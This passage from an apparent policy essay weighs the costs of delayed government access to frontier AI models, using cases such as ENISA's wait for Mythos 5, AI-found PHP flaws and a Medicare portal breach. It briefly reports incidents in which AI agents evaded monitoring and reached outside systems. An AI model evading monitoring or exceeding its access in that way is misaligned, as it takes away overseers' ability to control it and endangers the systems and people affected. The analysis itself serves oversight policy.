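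Such systems were in real danger even from attackers without Mythos. In October 2026 security companies disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Every version from the previous decade had at least one of them. Calif had found them in August with the help of a language model, and Wiz had used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz's researchers said that AI had made it much easier to turn such an old flaw into a working attack, according to Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Government websites in Europe were among those affected.

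The same episode suggests that ENISA could have done some of this work with another company's model, such as the one OpenAI offered the Commission in May, if ENISA had access by then. Suppose that testing with Mythos alone would have prevented 20% of attacks on European public systems, but that OpenAI's model and the partners' repairs would have prevented three-quarters of those anyway. Mythos would then prevent only an additional 5% of attacks, and the loss from a 90-day delay would fall from 1.8 units to 0.45.

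Late participation hardly mattered between 12 and 30 June, when Anthropic had switched Mythos 5 off for all customers because of the American export order. While the model was off, it posed little danger to European systems, and ENISA couldn't have tested with it.

ENISA had no say over whether Anthropic released Mythos 5. Findings from July could have reached Anthropic before it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and could have helped the AI Office write its August questions about safety. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access only on 10 September, too late for either. Europe's operators could still repair their systems in the autumn, but they had two fewer months to do it. ENISA doesn't run most of those systems, so it also has to warn the people who do and wait for them to act.

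The delay therefore did harm mainly if ENISA would have found flaws in European systems that nobody else was looking for. The Commission's statement confirmed that testing was under way but included no results. If ENISA published how many serious flaws Mythos 5 found in its first month, and how many of them OpenAI's models had missed, we could estimate the harm much better.

### Why a three-month wait can cost more than it seems

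Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after the first Mythos, and Mythos 5.1 about twelve weeks after that. ENISA waited about thirteen weeks for access to Mythos 5, so Mythos 5.1 was already out by the time the agency got it. If Anthropic released a new version once a year, the same wait would have left ENISA with access to the newest model for nine months.

Results from an old version of a model are still somewhat useful after a new one is released. If the old model could break into a certain kind of server, the new one very likely can too. The old model's failures are less informative, because the new one may succeed where it didn't. If testers conclude that a network is safe because the June model couldn't break into it, they could be wrong by September.

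The first handover of a model to outside testers matters most because a delay there can also hold up every later test. Testers have to build secure computers, agree terms and write their tests before they can start, and they can reuse much of this work for the next version. A delay of the same length in the fifth handover would be less serious, as long as the testers already had a recent version to work with.

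Some of the risk also comes before release, because developers use their models internally first. A government test just before release would have come too late to stop the Medicare agent if that model reached the public after June. Under that schedule, the government would never have tested the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't mean to release it.

Charnock and colleagues point out that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical tasks and use them to automate parts of AI research. They write that in the recent incidents, agents evaded monitoring and reached outside systems before those developers' controls had received "meaningful independent scrutiny". They want a continuous presence inside developers and additional investigations after a serious incident or a major change.

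Internal use before release adds to the number of days in the calculation. If staff use a model for 60 days before release and outside testers get it 90 days after release, the hazard has been present for 150 days. With the original numbers, the harm rises from 1.8 units to 3, assuming the testers could have examined the model from the start.

Running more agents can also raise the daily probability of a break-in. If one agent run in a billion ends in a break-in and the company carries out a million runs a day, the chance of a break-in is about 0.1% a day. At two million runs, it is about 0.2%, and the expected harm from a 90-day delay is 3.6 units, even though the agents have not become worse. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so even a very rare failure can happen several times. Safety improvements could lower the probability.

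### When waiting is the safer choice

Early access can also create risks. To look for flaws in an EU system, ENISA may have to let Anthropic's Mythos model examine it, and in June the two sides still had to settle what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) suggests that such access could be a security risk. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a search for weaknesses could leave the developer with a list of them that attackers would want to steal.

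In the original example, a 90-day delay causes 1.8 units of harm, so waiting is safer if rushing would add more than a 1.8% chance of a leak that also does 100 units of harm. But this justifies only the time that the two sides spend reducing the risk, not three months in which lawyers argue over the wording of a press release.

Duplicate testing is a weaker reason to wait, at least for the second tester. Suppose each testing body independently finds 60% of a model's serious problems. One body would miss 40% of them, two would miss 16%, three about 6% and four under 3%. The second test is well worth having, but the fourth adds little and takes as much of the developer's time. In practice, testers use similar methods and miss similar problems, so each additional test would add less than these figures suggest. A developer would have a fair argument for giving its newest model to two capable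 institutes and making the next few wait for the results, if those two shared what they found.

Some governments also think that agencies can protect themselves without the newest models. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, it advised them to fix neglected basics, even though it expected AI to shorten the time an attack takes from days to hours. Guidance from security agencies, reported by Cyber Daily, similarly recommends faster patching and dealing with old, unsupported systems. The Medicare portal was a dated system with an opening that needed no password, so fixing the basics would have protected this agency more than access to Mythos. This makes early model access less valuable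 and prompt incident reports more valuable, because an agency that has neglected its basics depends more on somebody telling it about an incident.

Outside assessments also take staff away from other work. Charnock and colleagues accept that assessments may slow or displace that work, and suggest standard contracts and a named company liaison to reduce the burden. If the engineers who would host a visitor are busy closing a known escape route, postponing the visit by two weeks could well be safer. The argument for delay gets weaker as the weeks pass, and it is also weak for small assessments, such as METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, which took one visitor three weeks.

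Delaying public disclosure is often justified if the people who can fix the problem already know. Calif found the PHP flaws in August, and both security companies coordinated with the team behind PHP. Website operators heard about the flaws in October, when they could install patches. Publishing the details in August would have helped attackers first. The Australian government had the same reason to keep the Medicare breach quiet for a few days in September while its staff repaired the portal. OpenAI's silence in August gave no such protection, because the agency that had to make the repair was among those it had not told.

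Missed hearings usually affect accountability more than immediate risk. When Sam Altman and Dario Amodei stayed away from the Australian Senate hearing on 1 October, Services Australia had known about the flaw in the portal for almost three weeks, and nothing either man could have said that day would have made the portal safer. Their absence did reduce accountability, because senators lost a chance to question them in public.

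A hearing can still affect safety later if it changes the law. Changing the law takes months, so a witness who testifies two weeks late may do no harm, but testimony given after the committee has reported cannot influence its recommendations. A chief executive who testified in December would have missed the joint committee's November report, but could still have given legislators useful information before they considered the AI safety legislation the government plans for 2027.
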